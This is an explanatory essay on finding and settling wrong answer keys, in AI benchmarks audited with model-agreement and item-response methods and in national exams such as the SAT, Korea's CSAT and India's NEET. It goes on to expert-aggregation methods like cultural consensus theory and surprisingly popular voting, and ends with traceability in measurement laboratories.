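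Some of the flaws were plain key errors. One GSM8K problem asks how much four girls raised for a carnival. The amounts are $750, $430, $700 and $300, which add up to $2,180, but the key is 2,280 because its author added 400 instead of the last 300. The key to an econometrics question defines a "parsimonious" model as one with too many variables, when it is one with as few as possible. But the 84% also includes faults in the scoring software, such as a program that accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". In a sample of 100 GSM8K questions, the reviewers judged about 30 invalid, and over 90% of those were scoring faults of this kind. The hit rate is therefore good evidence that the method finds broken items, but weaker evidence of how well it finds wrong keys.

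The method works better with more models and with models from more developers, because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

Cruder screens also find some wrong keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, checked by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered as keyed, and found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The remaining questions were hard, relied on an image, or referred to another question that the models hadn't seen. *From Small to Large* (2026) looked at medical questions that all twelve of its models had missed. On 94 of them, at least eight models gave the same unkeyed answer. An AI review found a fault in 59 of those keys (63%) but let the other 35 stand.

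*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses a more elaborate method, with data from 114 models and seven benchmarks. Its statistical model of an item adds a ceiling, *d*, the chance that an arbitrarily strong AI model would match the key. On a sound item, *d* should be close to 1. The method fits each item's results twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flags the item if the second version fits better, which happens when stronger models match the key less often. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most strongly flagged items to be mislabelled, but it may share the other strong models' mistakes. Simply counting how many of the ten strongest models reject the key did almost as well, at 91.5%.

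Land and Bikel acknowledge that their method has the same weakness as the bar exam statistics. If weak models guess and strong ones choose the same plausible distractor, the result looks exactly like a wrong key, so they treat the flagged items as a list for human review. Before fitting, they also had to set aside items that every model answered the same way, since those contain no differences to analyse.

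On GPQA, the choice of models strongly affects which items get flagged. Land and Bikel flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond items they analysed, about 4%. They didn't try to establish whether those six keys were wrong, because that would have taken experts in each field. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used panels of only six models, most of them small, and asked each model every question 20 times. They flagged an item when weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would explain. On the full GPQA, they flagged between 48% and 58% of the items, depending on the panel, the highest rate of the six benchmarks they tested. This is probably because small models that can't work out a graduate-level question still lean consistently towards one option, and sometimes the weaker model happens to lean towards the key. It's unlikely that half of GPQA's keys are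 wrong. Hu and colleagues present their flags as a guide for reviewers, not as confirmed defects, but even the shortest of their three lists would give reviewers 216 graduate-level questions to check.

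## What happens when a wrong key is found after the exam?

Once reviewers confirm that a key is wrong, the examiners have to decide what happens to the scores. They can change the key, accept a second answer, give everyone the point, or drop the item and score the exam without it.

In a hypothetical test of ten items, the pass mark is 70% and the recorded answer to the last item is A. Ana, Ben and Chloe each answered six of the other nine correctly. On the last item, Ana chose A, Ben chose B and Chloe chose C. After the test, Ben makes a good case for B.

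| Decision | Ana (chose A) | Ben (chose B) | Chloe (chose C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A as the key | 7 of 10, passes | 6 of 10, fails | 6 of 10, fails |
| Change the key to B | 6 of 10, fails | 7 of 10, passes | 6 of 10, fails |
| Accept both A and B | 7 of 10, passes | 7 of 10, passes | 6 of 10, fails |
| Credit everyone | 7 of 10, passes | 7 of 10, passes | 7 of 10, passes |
| Drop the item | 6 of 9, fails | 6 of 9, fails | 6 of 9, fails |

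Whatever remedy the examiners choose, anyone who answered seven or more of the other nine items correctly passes, and anyone who answered five or fewer correctly fails. The choice matters only to people who got exactly six, but a national exam can have thousands of them.

If the examiners drop the item, all three candidates fail, because 6 of 9 is only 67%. If they also lower the pass mark to six correct answers, all three pass, as they would if everyone had received the point. If an exam only ranks its candidates, dropping an item and crediting everyone produce the same ranking, because both remove every difference the item made.

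The possible remedies depend on what is wrong with the item. If the key lists the wrong option, correcting it gives the most accurate scores, but it takes a point from Ana, who may already have her result. If two answers are defensible, the examiners can accept both. If no option is correct, they can only credit everyone or drop the item. In June 2026, typographical errors left two questions on New York State's school biology exam without a correct option. In its *Notice to Teachers* (2026), the New York State Education Department told schools to credit every student for both questions.

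None of these remedies can restore the points candidates lost on other questions because the faulty item took up their time. A candidate who spends ten minutes on an impossible question, for example, may lose points on the next three.

### How errors come to light

Exam bodies can settle much of this before anyone finds an error. The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Quality Control* (Allalouf, 2011) advises them to decide in advance who has the final say when a question turns out to have no correct answer, or more than one, and how to handle mistakes they discover after releasing scores. It also advises them to let test-takers challenge the key and to keep a document that justifies the scoring of each item.

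India's National Testing Agency (NTA) publishes a provisional key and lets candidates dispute answers for a fee per answer. Subject experts rule on the objections, and the agency then issues a final key and calculates final scores. South Korea's exam body also accepts objections for a few days after its university entrance exam. The timing matters because universities act on scores quickly. Education Week (2006) reported that Rutgers University admitted seven more students and gave two others scholarships after the College Board, which sponsors the SAT college entrance test, corrected misreported scores in 2006. Those errors were in the scoring rather than the key, but a wrong key can also distort admissions and scholarship decisions.

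An exam body's own statisticians can find some errors without any complaint. In a statistical review, College Board officials discovered that they had wrongly equated scores on exams that included mathematics and Japanese (Education Week, 1998). Equating adjusts for differences in difficulty between versions of a test, so that a 500 means the same from year to year. The correction lowered scores by 15 to 20 points on average and by up to 100 for some weaker students. An equating error shifts many scores at once, so it is fairly easy to see in the totals.

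A wrong key on one item can go undetected even in an enormous sample. A mathematics question on the 1980 PSAT, a practice version of the SAT, described two pyramids, one with a triangular base and one with a square base. All the triangular faces were equilateral and the same size. Candidates had to imagine joining the pyramids so that one triangular face of each matched exactly, and then count the exposed faces of the new solid. The key was seven, because the pyramids have four and five faces and two of the nine disappear at the join.

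The correct answer is five. Neighbouring triangular faces meet at about 70.5° in the triangular pyramid and about 109.5° in the square one. These angles add up to 180°, so along two edges of the join, a face of one pyramid lies in the same plane as a face of the other, and the two form a single face. Daniel Lowen, a Florida student, pointed this out.

Wainer (1981), in *Pyramid Power*, re-examined the answers of almost 830,000 test-takers and found that even a detailed statistical analysis of them all would not have revealed the error to the testing company. This is probably because most strong candidates subtracted the two joined faces and stopped there, as the question's author had, so the item's discrimination would have looked good.

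### The SAT's rolling circle, 1982

Candidates found several errors in admission tests within a short time, probably largely because a recent New York law gave test-takers access to the questions and answers after the exam. Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT* describes an item from October 1980 that asked which row of numbers contained "both the square of an integer and the cube of a different integer". The key was the row with 9 and 8, which are 3² and 2³. Michael Galligan, a 17-year-old in New York, noticed that another row contained 4 and 8. These are the square and the cube of 2, but 4 is also the square of −2, so that row was also correct. Rescoring raised 20,000 of the 87,000 scores in New York State by an average of 10 points, and between 40 and 50 more students won state scholarships.

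The best-known error followed on 1 May 1982. The question showed a circle, A, touching another circle, B, whose radius was three times as long. Candidates had to say how many revolutions A makes as it rolls around B before its centre first returns to the starting point. The options were 3/2, 3, 6, 9/2 and 9, and the key was 3.

The reasoning behind the key compares the two circumferences. If A has radius *r*, its circumference is 2π*r* and B's is 6π*r*, so A's edge fits around B three times. That would be the right count if A rolled along a straight line of length 6π*r*. But A's centre stays at a distance of *r* + 3*r* = 4*r* from the centre of B, so it travels around a circle of length 8π*r*. A circle that rolls without slipping turns once for every 2π*r* that its centre moves, on a curve as on a straight line. Dividing 8π*r* by 2π*r* gives four revolutions, which was not among the options.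 (Two equal coins show the same effect. A coin rolled once around the edge of another turns twice, although the edges are the same length.)

According to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982), three high-school students in New York independently found the error. About 300,000 people had taken the test. The College Board accepted that the answer was four, dropped the question and recalculated everyone's mathematics score. It also told 3,000 colleges to expect new results. It did not say how many scores would change, but said that most would stay the same and the rest would move by up to 10 points on the 200-to-800 scale. This was the fourth error found in the SAT in two years.

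The intended answer is partly defensible. Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1983), in *Was There One Distractor Too Many?*, examined the answers of more than 100,000 test-takers and ran two small studies with a physical model of the circles. They concluded that the question could be considered ambiguous because it doesn't specify a frame of reference. Someone looking down at the page sees A turn four times, while someone standing at the centre of B and turning to keep facing A sees it turn three times. But almost nobody noticed this ambiguity, so it can hardly explain why most people answered as they did.

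### Korea's biology question, 2021

The College Board admitted within weeks that its key was wrong, because anyone can check the geometry. South Korea's exam body defended its key even though it knew that the question contained a contradiction.

The Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation (KICE) runs the College Scholastic Ability Test, the national university entrance exam. On 18 November 2021, the last question in Life Science II described two populations of animals. One was in Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, meaning that its gene frequencies stay the same from one generation to the next and determine how common each combination of genes is. Candidates had to work out which population it was and then judge three statements. The journalist Han reported in *CSAT Objections 'All No Issues'* that the key was option 5 and that about 24.6% of candidates chose it.

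The problem came from a condition that gene variant B was equally common in both populations. According to Kim's *"Contradictory but Hard to Understand"... Teachers Underestimating Suneung Examinees*, candidates who used this condition and worked through the possible cases found that one population had to contain −10 animals with two copies of the other variant, B\*.

A simpler, invented example shows how a negative count can arise. Each animal carries two copies of the gene, so 100 animals carry 200. If 20% of those copies are B\*, there are 40 copies of B\*. Suppose the question also implies that 60 animals have exactly one copy of B\*. They alone carry 60 copies, 20 too many, so the total can be 40 only if −10 animals have two copies. Each figure looks reasonable by itself, and someone who solves the problem without counting the animals with two copies won't notice the contradiction.

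KICE received 1,014 submissions about the whole exam. Of these, 473 were genuine objections, and they covered 76 questions. On 29 November it announced that it had found nothing wrong with any of the questions. It conceded that the conditions of the biology question were incomplete, but argued that the question still distinguished stronger candidates from weaker ones.

KICE had expert support for this. Kim reports that 15 of the 16 professors and teachers KICE consulted backed option 5, and one withheld judgment because the question contained an error. The 15 had also seen the contradiction, but they thought option 5 was the best of those offered and that candidates were unlikely to use the troublesome condition under exam pressure. *If the Court Continues to Decide CSAT Answers*, by the education professor Song Ki-chang in Asia Economy, recounts that KICE also asked three academic societies,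 and that two saw no problem while the third could not agree on a conclusion.

Geneticists outside Korea also took up the question. Jonathan Pritchard, a population geneticist at Stanford University, shared it online, and a doctoral student in his group found the contradiction.

On 2 December, 92 candidates sued. A week later the Seoul Administrative Court suspended the key, so KICE had to send out score reports with the Life Science II result left blank. On 15 December the court cancelled the key. Choi's *Court Cancels Decision on Correct Answer for CSAT Life Science II Question* sets out the court's reasoning. Meeting all the question's conditions would require a population with a negative number of animals, which is impossible. The error had stopped some candidates from reaching an answer, even though their method was sound, because it differed from the question writer's. To choose option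 5, they would have had to ignore either a stated condition or a principle of biology. The court rejected KICE's claim that the question separated stronger candidates from weaker ones, because it saw no meaningful difference in ability between those who chose option 5 and those who didn't.

KICE did not appeal. It gave everyone credit the same day, and its president resigned. The head of its exam division said the reviewers had apparently thought the extra conditions could be ignored, Han reported in *Life Science II 'No Correct Answer', All Marked Correct*.

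Crediting everyone still hurt some candidates. Korean universities use standard scores, which depend on how far a candidate is above or below the average. Candidates who had chosen option 5 already had the points, so they gained nothing while the average rose. *Don't fool students again*, a Korea JoongAng Daily editorial, reported 6,515 candidates and predicted that the average would rise by 1.5 points, which is consistent with three quarters of them having missed a two-point question. According to Han in *Retake Grading*, the highest standard score fell from 69 to 68, and the number of people in the top grade fell from 309 to 269. KICE said this was not a loss because it had not yet issued the subject's scores.

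Song thinks the court should have examined how KICE handled the objections and left the biology to educators. Song also wonders why the court's expert advisers reached a different conclusion from KICE's. That worry is reasonable when specialists disagree about the science, but here KICE's own consultants mostly accepted that the conditions contradicted each other. The remaining question was whether an exam may penalise someone for taking every stated condition seriously, and judges are reasonably well placed to decide that.

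The court reached its decision only 27 days after the exam. In an earlier dispute, over a geography question in the 2014 edition of the same exam, a first court ruled for KICE because the ambiguity did not prevent candidates from choosing an answer. An appeal court reversed this ruling in October 2014. Universities had filled their places long before then and had to admit additional students.

### India's physics question, 2024

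In the Korean case the candidates were right. In India, candidates persuaded the exam body to replace a correct key with a worse one.

More than two million people took NEET-UG, India's entrance exam for undergraduate medical courses, in May 2024. One physics question gave two statements about atoms and asked which were true. The second was that atoms of each element are stable and emit their characteristic spectrum. The NTA's provisional key correctly treated this statement as false, because every uranium atom, for example, is radioactive and therefore unstable.

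Thousands of candidates objected, many of whom had learned the disputed claim from an older edition of the national school textbook. The NTA then accepted both the answer that treated the second statement as false and the one that treated it as true. NEET-UG gives four marks for a correct answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, so the change added five marks to the score of everyone who had followed the old textbook. It raised 44 candidates to a perfect score of 720.

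India's Supreme Court was already hearing petitions about leaked papers in the same exam. On 22 July it asked the director of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, a leading science and engineering university, to appoint three experts and report by noon the next day. The panel found that only the original answer was correct, and the court ordered the NTA to rescore on that basis. More than 400,000 candidates lost five marks each, and the number with perfect scores fell from 61 to 17.

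Accepting two answers on a competitive exam hurts the candidates who knew that the statement was false, even though it looks generous. In the NTA's case, these candidates lost their advantage over those who didn't know, and some of them could have lost a place at medical school. Like the old exam answer on stomach ulcers, the NTA's compromise would have been easier to defend if the exam had been meant to test only what candidates had been taught.

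The objection window alerted the agency to the conflict between the textbooks. But an objection shows only that someone disagrees with the key, so the exam body still has to find out who is right. In this case, three outside physicists determined that in about a day.

### How often exam keys fail

No one can give a reliable rate of wrong keys, because the public record contains only errors that somebody noticed and an exam body or court acknowledged. The Korean exam has one of the clearer records. Han's *Half of the Reported Errors in Past CSAT Questions* cites a count by Jongno Academy, a private tutoring company, of nine faulty questions through the 2021 biology item. KICE accepted more than one answer for six and credited everyone for the other three.

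The exam began in 1994 and has several hundred questions a year across all its subjects, so nine errors amount to about one question in a thousand at most. That is far below the 42% of FrontierMath that needed correcting, but the comparison makes the exam look better than it should because nobody has rechecked every old Korean question. The pyramid item shows that a wrong key can go unnoticed in the results of 830,000 people.

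Careful review hasn't eliminated wrong keys, even for simple content. The November 2014 exam had two questions for which KICE accepted more than one answer, the first time this had happened, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *2 bum questions in latest CSAT*. One, in the English section, described a rise from 2% to 20% as an increase of 18 percent instead of 18 percentage points, a distinction well within the competence of everyone who reviewed the question.

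Errors in these exams are easier to find because hundreds of thousands of people see the questions, and many of them have a strong reason to prove a key wrong. In 1982, only three of 300,000 test takers reported the error in the rolling-circle question. A random sample of 1,000 test takers would have had about a 1% chance of including any of those three. A benchmark developer who keeps questions secret so that AI models can't train on them gives up most of this scrutiny.

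Counts of acknowledged errors also leave out disputes that no calculation can settle. In November 2025, a professor at the Korean university POSTECH argued that question 17 in the exam's Korean-language section had no correct answer. The question was based on a philosophical passage so difficult that the professor, who has published on the philosophy of identity, needed 20 minutes to understand it. Asia Economy's *POSTECH Professor Claims No Correct Answer for CSAT Korean Question 17* reports the objection that the keyed answer relied on a superficial similarity of wording and contained a logical error. The biology candidates could point to a population of −10 animals, but only expert judgment can settle a dispute over what a passage of philosophy implies.

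## How is a key set when experts disagree?

Two philosophers can read the same exam passage and choose different answers, but the exam body still has to record one as correct. It needs to find out why they disagree before it counts votes, because the right response depends on the cause.

### Slips, ambiguous questions and unsettled fields

An expert who reads "least likely" as "most likely" has made a slip. The exam body can ask them the question again and request their reasoning as well as their answer, preferably without revealing that they were in the minority. This corrects most slips, and neither the question nor the key needs to change.

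Experts may also differ because they understood the question differently. If the boiling-point question omits its sea-level condition, reviewers who agree about the physics may choose 90 °C or 100 °C depending on the altitude they assume. Asking again or adding reviewers won't help, so the author has to rewrite the question.

If experts still disagree after agreeing on what the question means, the matter is probably unsettled in their field. Physicists have argued for about a century over what happens when someone measures a quantum system, and rewording the question won't make a panel of them agree. An exam can leave such a question out or give credit for more than one answer.

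*Ensuring content validity of psychological and educational tests* (Beck, 2020), a review in Frontline Learning Research, distinguishes between established facts, facts that nobody has established yet, and personal judgments. For example, the number of traffic accidents worldwide on a particular holiday has a true value, but experts can only estimate it until someone does the research. Beck would keep questions like this out of tests. Whether a test question is clear or relevant is a personal judgment, and a vote can only show how many people share it.

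Beck considers it a mistake to settle established facts by majority vote, because if a question has one true answer, competent experts will all give it, and the developer can stop consulting anyone who doesn't. This is reasonable when the developer can look up the answer. It is much less helpful at the frontier of a field, where the developer may have no way to tell which of two specialists is wrong. Testing the experts first would help, but Beck points out that this leads to an infinite regress, because that test needs a key too.

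### Rules for settling a disagreement

The strictest rule is to keep an item only if all reviewers give the same answer. If three reviewers are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items and their mistakes are independent, all three will be right on 72.9% of the items and all three wrong on 0.1%. The rule then keeps 73% of the items, and only about 1 in 730 of those has a wrong key. But the discarded 27% will probably include many of the hardest items, which are especially useful in a frontier benchmark.

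An equally weighted majority vote among the same reviewers keeps every item and leaves 2.8% of the keys wrong, compared with 10% for a single reviewer. Voting works only if reviewers are right more often than wrong and don't make the same mistakes.

Under adjudication, two reviewers answer first and a senior colleague settles their disagreements. If the reviewers disagree on 18% of items and make the same mistake on another 1%, and the colleague is right 97% of the time, about 1.5% of the final keys are wrong. Most of those errors are the reviewers' shared mistakes, which even a perfect adjudicator would leave uncorrected because agreement ends the review. The rule also assumes that the senior colleague knows more, when they may only have worked in the field for longer.

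The Delphi method replaces the vote with several rounds of written discussion. In each round, the test developer collects the experts' opinions and sends them to everyone, until the experts reach a consensus or at least a clear majority. The method is good at correcting slips, since an expert who overlooked a condition can read a colleague's comment about it. However, when people exchange opinions on a yes-or-no question, the majority tends to grow whether or not it is right. If ten experts split seven to three in the first round and agree unanimously in the third, their agreement is stronger evidence than the original split only if someone produced an argument that the others could check. Developers should therefore keep the first-round answers.

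Many developers have no clear rule for settling disagreements between experts. Beck reviewed 72 reports on the development of psychological and educational tests, most of them from German research programmes and two American journals. Developers had consulted experts in 56 of the projects, at least 1,261 experts in all. Beck concluded that when the experts contradicted each other, "there is almost always no criterion enabling a decision between them". Developers often averaged the answers or overruled the minority without examining the reasons. One team asked 24 experts to rate items from 1 to 4 and used the middle of the scale, 2.5, as the cutoff. It dropped an item that averaged 2.4 and kept one that averaged 2.8 for extensive revision.

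The review covers mostly research instruments, whose developers asked experts about an item's relevance or wording more often than about its key. It is therefore weak evidence about licensing exams, which have standing committees for disputes over keys. It is more relevant to AI benchmarks, since research teams usually build those too.

### Partial credit for minority answers

Medical educators use the script concordance test for cases in which good doctors disagree. The candidate reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis, learns one new fact, and judges how it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, on a scale from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts takes the same test, and the candidate's credit for a response is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular response.

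In an invented item, a 60-year-old has shoulder pain, and the doctor suspects a torn tendon. The doctor then finds that the patient can't raise the arm, although the doctor can raise it for them. The split among ten experts in the table comes from *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, where Wan, Tor and Hudson use it to illustrate the scoring.

| Response | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
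|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who chose it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1 |

The ten experts average only 0.77 when scored against their own key. *Examination of the Aggregate Scoring Method in a Judgment Concordance Test* (Deschênes, Dionne and colleagues, 2023) describes the panel's average score as a critical issue for this kind of scoring. A candidate can beat most experts by always predicting the most common opinion.

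A candidate can also do well without any medical reasoning. In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage reanalysed results and found that a candidate who chose 0 on every item would have outscored most of those who used the scale properly. Experts tend to avoid the ends of the scale, and some choose 0 when unsure, so 0 earns some credit on many items, though only 0.14 on the shoulder item. A candidate who picks +2 when the panel leans towards −1 gets no credit. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend this scoring method.

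The scoring also credits a minority answer regardless of why an expert chose it. The one expert who chose 0 may have reasoned that a nerve injury would produce the same weakness, or may have misread the scale. In either case, a candidate who answers 0 earns 0.14.

To tell these cases apart, Perdrix et al. (2026) asked 16 physiotherapists to justify their answers to 21 items. In 37 of the 336 answers (11%), the justification seemed to contradict the answer or failed to support it, although 20 of these were doubtful because the expert had written too little. A statistical screen for unexpected answers flagged 11 answers. Only three of them were among the 37, and none were among the six clearest inconsistencies. Statistics alone can't detect an answer given by mistake if it matches the panel's.

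The statistics showed that one physiotherapist repeatedly disagreed with the rest of the panel. This person's justifications matched their answers, so the disagreements were not slips. Two researchers independently checked five of the answers against physiotherapy theory and clinical practice, and both judged all five invalid.

### Estimating accuracy without a key

More accurate experts' votes should carry more weight, but measuring their accuracy seems to require the key that the developer is trying to establish. Anthropologists face the same difficulty when they study what a community knows about subjects such as plants or illnesses, because they don't know the right answers.

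Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed a solution called cultural consensus theory. The theory starts from the observation that people who know a subject tend to give the same answers, while people who guess agree only by chance. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares this to losing a test's answer key and recovering it from the answers of people who know the subject.

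Romney and colleagues make three assumptions:

- **One truth:** each question has a single correct answer that applies to everyone.
- **Independence:** people answer separately, and their answers are related only because each person knows some of the truth.
- **Equal difficulty:** each person has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question.

Let *D* be the share of answers that a person knows. They guess the rest, so on true-false questions they are right with probability *D* + (1 − *D*)/2. If two people agree on a share *M* of the questions, then 2*M* − 1 should equal the product of their *D* values. One pair gives only one equation for two unknowns, but three people form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three *D* values.

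Imagine that Dana, Eli and Farah answer 200 true-false questions. Dana and Eli agree on 136, Dana and Farah on 127, and Eli and Farah on 112. Two people who guessed every answer would agree on about 100. The products are therefore 0.36 for Dana and Eli, 0.27 for Dana and Farah, and 0.12 for Eli and Farah. Multiplying Dana's two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Dana's *D*:

0.36 × 0.27 / 0.12 = 0.81

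So Dana's *D* is 0.9, which means Eli's is 0.4 and Farah's is 0.3. When we add their lucky guesses, we get accuracies of 95%, 70% and 65% without using an answer key.

On one question, Dana answers "true" and the other two answer "false". If the statement is true, the probability of this pattern is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.35, or about 0.100. If it is false, the probability is 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.65, or about 0.023. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, Dana's answer outweighs the other two, and the odds are now about 4.4 to 1 in favour of "true", a probability of 81%. However, a 19% chance of error is too high for a key, so a careful developer would send the question for further review.

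Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-false questions on general knowledge. Without using the real key, the method recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. Its estimates of the students' knowledge correlated at 0.93 with their actual scores. With only four of the students, it recovered 37 answers. It got one of the other three wrong with a calculated confidence of 98%, because the two best students in the group had agreed on the wrong answer.

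The theory can also show when a group has no shared answers. Romney and colleagues analysed the views of about two dozen people in a Guatemalan town on 27 diseases. If the answers reflect one shared truth, a single pattern should explain most of the agreement between people. For questions about which diseases are contagious, one pattern explained 69% of the variation and the next explained 8%. For questions about which diseases need "hot" or "cold" medicines, a traditional distinction, the two largest patterns explained 23% and 20%. The researchers concluded that the group had no common view on the medicines, so any key for those questions would have been arbitrary. A similar analysis could help a benchmark developer detect that a field is unsettled, provided that enough experts answered the same questions.

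Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had earlier developed a related method for patient records. It estimates each doctor's error rate separately for each true answer. This matters because a cautious doctor may miss almost no cancers but diagnose cancer in many healthy people. We should trust this doctor's "healthy" more than their "cancer", but a single accuracy figure would hide the difference.

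The method can start with the majority answers as a provisional key. It calculates how often each doctor departs from that key, and in which direction. It then uses these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and uses the new probabilities to update the error rates. It repeats these two steps until the figures stop changing.

Both methods need many answers from each person to similar questions. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) note in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* that approaches based on Dawid and Skene's fail when people's error rates change from task to task. This is likely on a frontier benchmark, where a mathematician may be nearly infallible on knots but unreliable on prime numbers, and may review only a few problems in either area. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that their method tolerates fairly large differences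 in difficulty, but they advise against relying too heavily on its result for any particular question.

### When experts share a mistake

Majority votes and both statistical methods treat agreement as evidence because they assume that experts make mistakes independently. If five experts are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, the odds that their unanimous answer is right are 9⁵ to 1, or 59,049 to 1.

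Now suppose that 2% of the questions touch on a common misconception, and that each expert has a 90% chance of holding it. If each expert is right about 92% of the time on the other questions, their overall accuracy is still 90%. The five experts will be unanimously wrong on about 1.2% of the questions and unanimously right on about 63%, so a unanimous answer is wrong about one time in 55. With ten experts, it is still wrong about one time in 60, because most of the extra experts hold the same misconception.

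The method gave the wrong answer to only one of the questions that Romney and colleagues put to 41 students. That question stated that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton. Most of the students answered "true", but the star was Kirk Douglas. The researchers wrote that "we can never guard against such errors completely".

Shared mistakes can also distort the weights. Suppose we replace 30 of the 200 questions with ones on which Eli and Farah share a misconception and Dana knows the truth. Dana now agrees with Eli on about 116 questions and with Farah on about 108, while Eli and Farah agree on about 125. The same calculation gives Dana a *D* of 0.23, Eli 0.71 and Farah 0.35. Dana is still right on about 96% of the questions, but the method ranks Dana last and would give Eli's vote the most weight.

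Searching for a second pattern might expose the problem if there were more reviewers, but with only three, the calculation uses all the data and leaves none to check the result against. A misconception that affects 15% of the questions is an extreme case, but it is conceivable if two of the three reviewers trained in the same research group.

### Asking experts to predict the vote

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to find the truth even when most people are wrong. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give it. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

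The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote. "No", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular because it gets more votes than predicted.

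Prelec and colleagues explain why this works by imagining two worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say yes. In the real world, where it is not, 60% do. People know these two percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote, 60%, is below the average prediction, which indicates that Philadelphia is not the capital. The majority answer alone could not have shown this, because most people say yes in both worlds.

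Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. In the survey on Philadelphia, people who were wrong were about as confident as those who were right. Prelec and colleagues also construct two questions that have opposite correct answers, but on which ideal reasoners would produce the same votes and confidence levels.

Across 490 questions, their method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest for state capitals (48%) and smaller for general knowledge (14%). The method also did best on a test that resembles expert review, in which 25 dermatologists judged whether 80 skin growths were benign or malignant and the researchers knew the biopsy results. When art professionals estimated the prices of paintings, the majority recognised a $100,000 work as worth more than $30,000 only about 10% of the time, although the average professional did so about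 30% of the time. Most had sensibly assumed that an unfamiliar painting was cheap, and the vote counted that assumption once for each person who made it. The method corrected for this by accepting the higher price when it had only about a quarter of the votes.

Results on predictions of future events are less impressive. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the method with a majority vote on sports matches and elections:

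| People making the predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Students, football | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Students with top scores on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Self-declared experts, elections | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| People with top scores on a politics quiz, elections | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball followers | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Most of these differences are small, and the advantage among the students who did well on the football quiz is two and a half matches out of 216. Also, nobody can know the result of a match in advance, whereas someone may already know the answer to an exam question. But the election results suggest that developers should choose experts by what they can demonstrate, because the people who merely described themselves as extremely knowledgeable did worse under both methods.

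According to Hosseini and colleagues, the theoretical guarantee also requires people who give an answer to consider it more probable than people who give any other answer do. People must also have a realistic idea of how others will vote. Real groups may not meet these conditions. If 3% of a profession believe in a fringe theory and everyone else expects only 1% to believe in it, the theory is surprisingly popular whether or not it is true.

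Even under ideal conditions, the method finds only the answer that best fits the evidence its respondents have. For example, it might have identified a bacterium as the cause of most stomach ulcers once a few doctors had good evidence for this and knew that their colleagues disagreed. Before anyone had that evidence, no way of counting doctors' votes would have reliably produced the right key.

The method also needs a fairly large panel, because it compares the average predicted share of the vote for an answer with the actual share. Prelec and colleagues had at least 12 people answer each question. With two reviewers, an answer's share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one reviewer's mistake can decide which answer is surprisingly popular.

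## How do measurement laboratories certify a value nobody can look up?

Measurement laboratories also have to record correct answers without an answer key. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sells vials of frozen human serum, the liquid part of blood, and states that each gram contains 3.06 nanograms of a by-product of vitamin D. Nobody could look up this figure before NIST measured it, and every measurement method can go wrong.

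The serum is a certified reference material, a uniform, stable sample sold with a stated value, the uncertainty of that value, and evidence that connects it to an accepted system of units. The 3.06 is a reference value, which a laboratory assigns to a material or quantity so that others can check their measurements against it. A laboratory that buys the serum can measure it as if its content were unknown. If its instrument shows 3.6 nanograms, its results for patients are probably too high as well. NIST's *Standard Reference Materials* lists more than 1,200 such products, including coal, steel and mussel tissue.

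Laboratories also use reference materials for calibration, which establishes the amount that each instrument reading represents. Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues (2020), in *Metrological Tools for the Reference Materials and Reference Instruments*, warn against using the same material both to calibrate a method and to validate it. An instrument adjusted to give the right value for a sample will give that value again when the sample is remeasured, so the second measurement shows only that the instrument is stable. A question author who confirms a key by rereading their own solution has the same problem.

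### Traceability and uncertainty

Hospitals rarely calibrate directly against NIST's materials, because NIST can't make enough of them for daily use. It mostly supplies companies that produce their own reference materials, and hospitals calibrate against those. A patient's result therefore depends on a chain of comparisons.

The international vocabulary of metrology, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines a measurement result as traceable if records link it to a reference by an "unbroken chain of calibrations". Each calibration adds some uncertainty, so a longer chain can only increase the total. If a hospital calibrates with a company's material that has an uncertainty of 1%, and its own measurement independently adds 2%, the combined uncertainty is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2%.

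JCGM also notes that traceability does not guarantee that a result is free of mistakes. An error at the top of the chain passes down to every result below it. The nursing exams that tie each key to a textbook have something like traceability, and the textbook's errors would pass into their keys.

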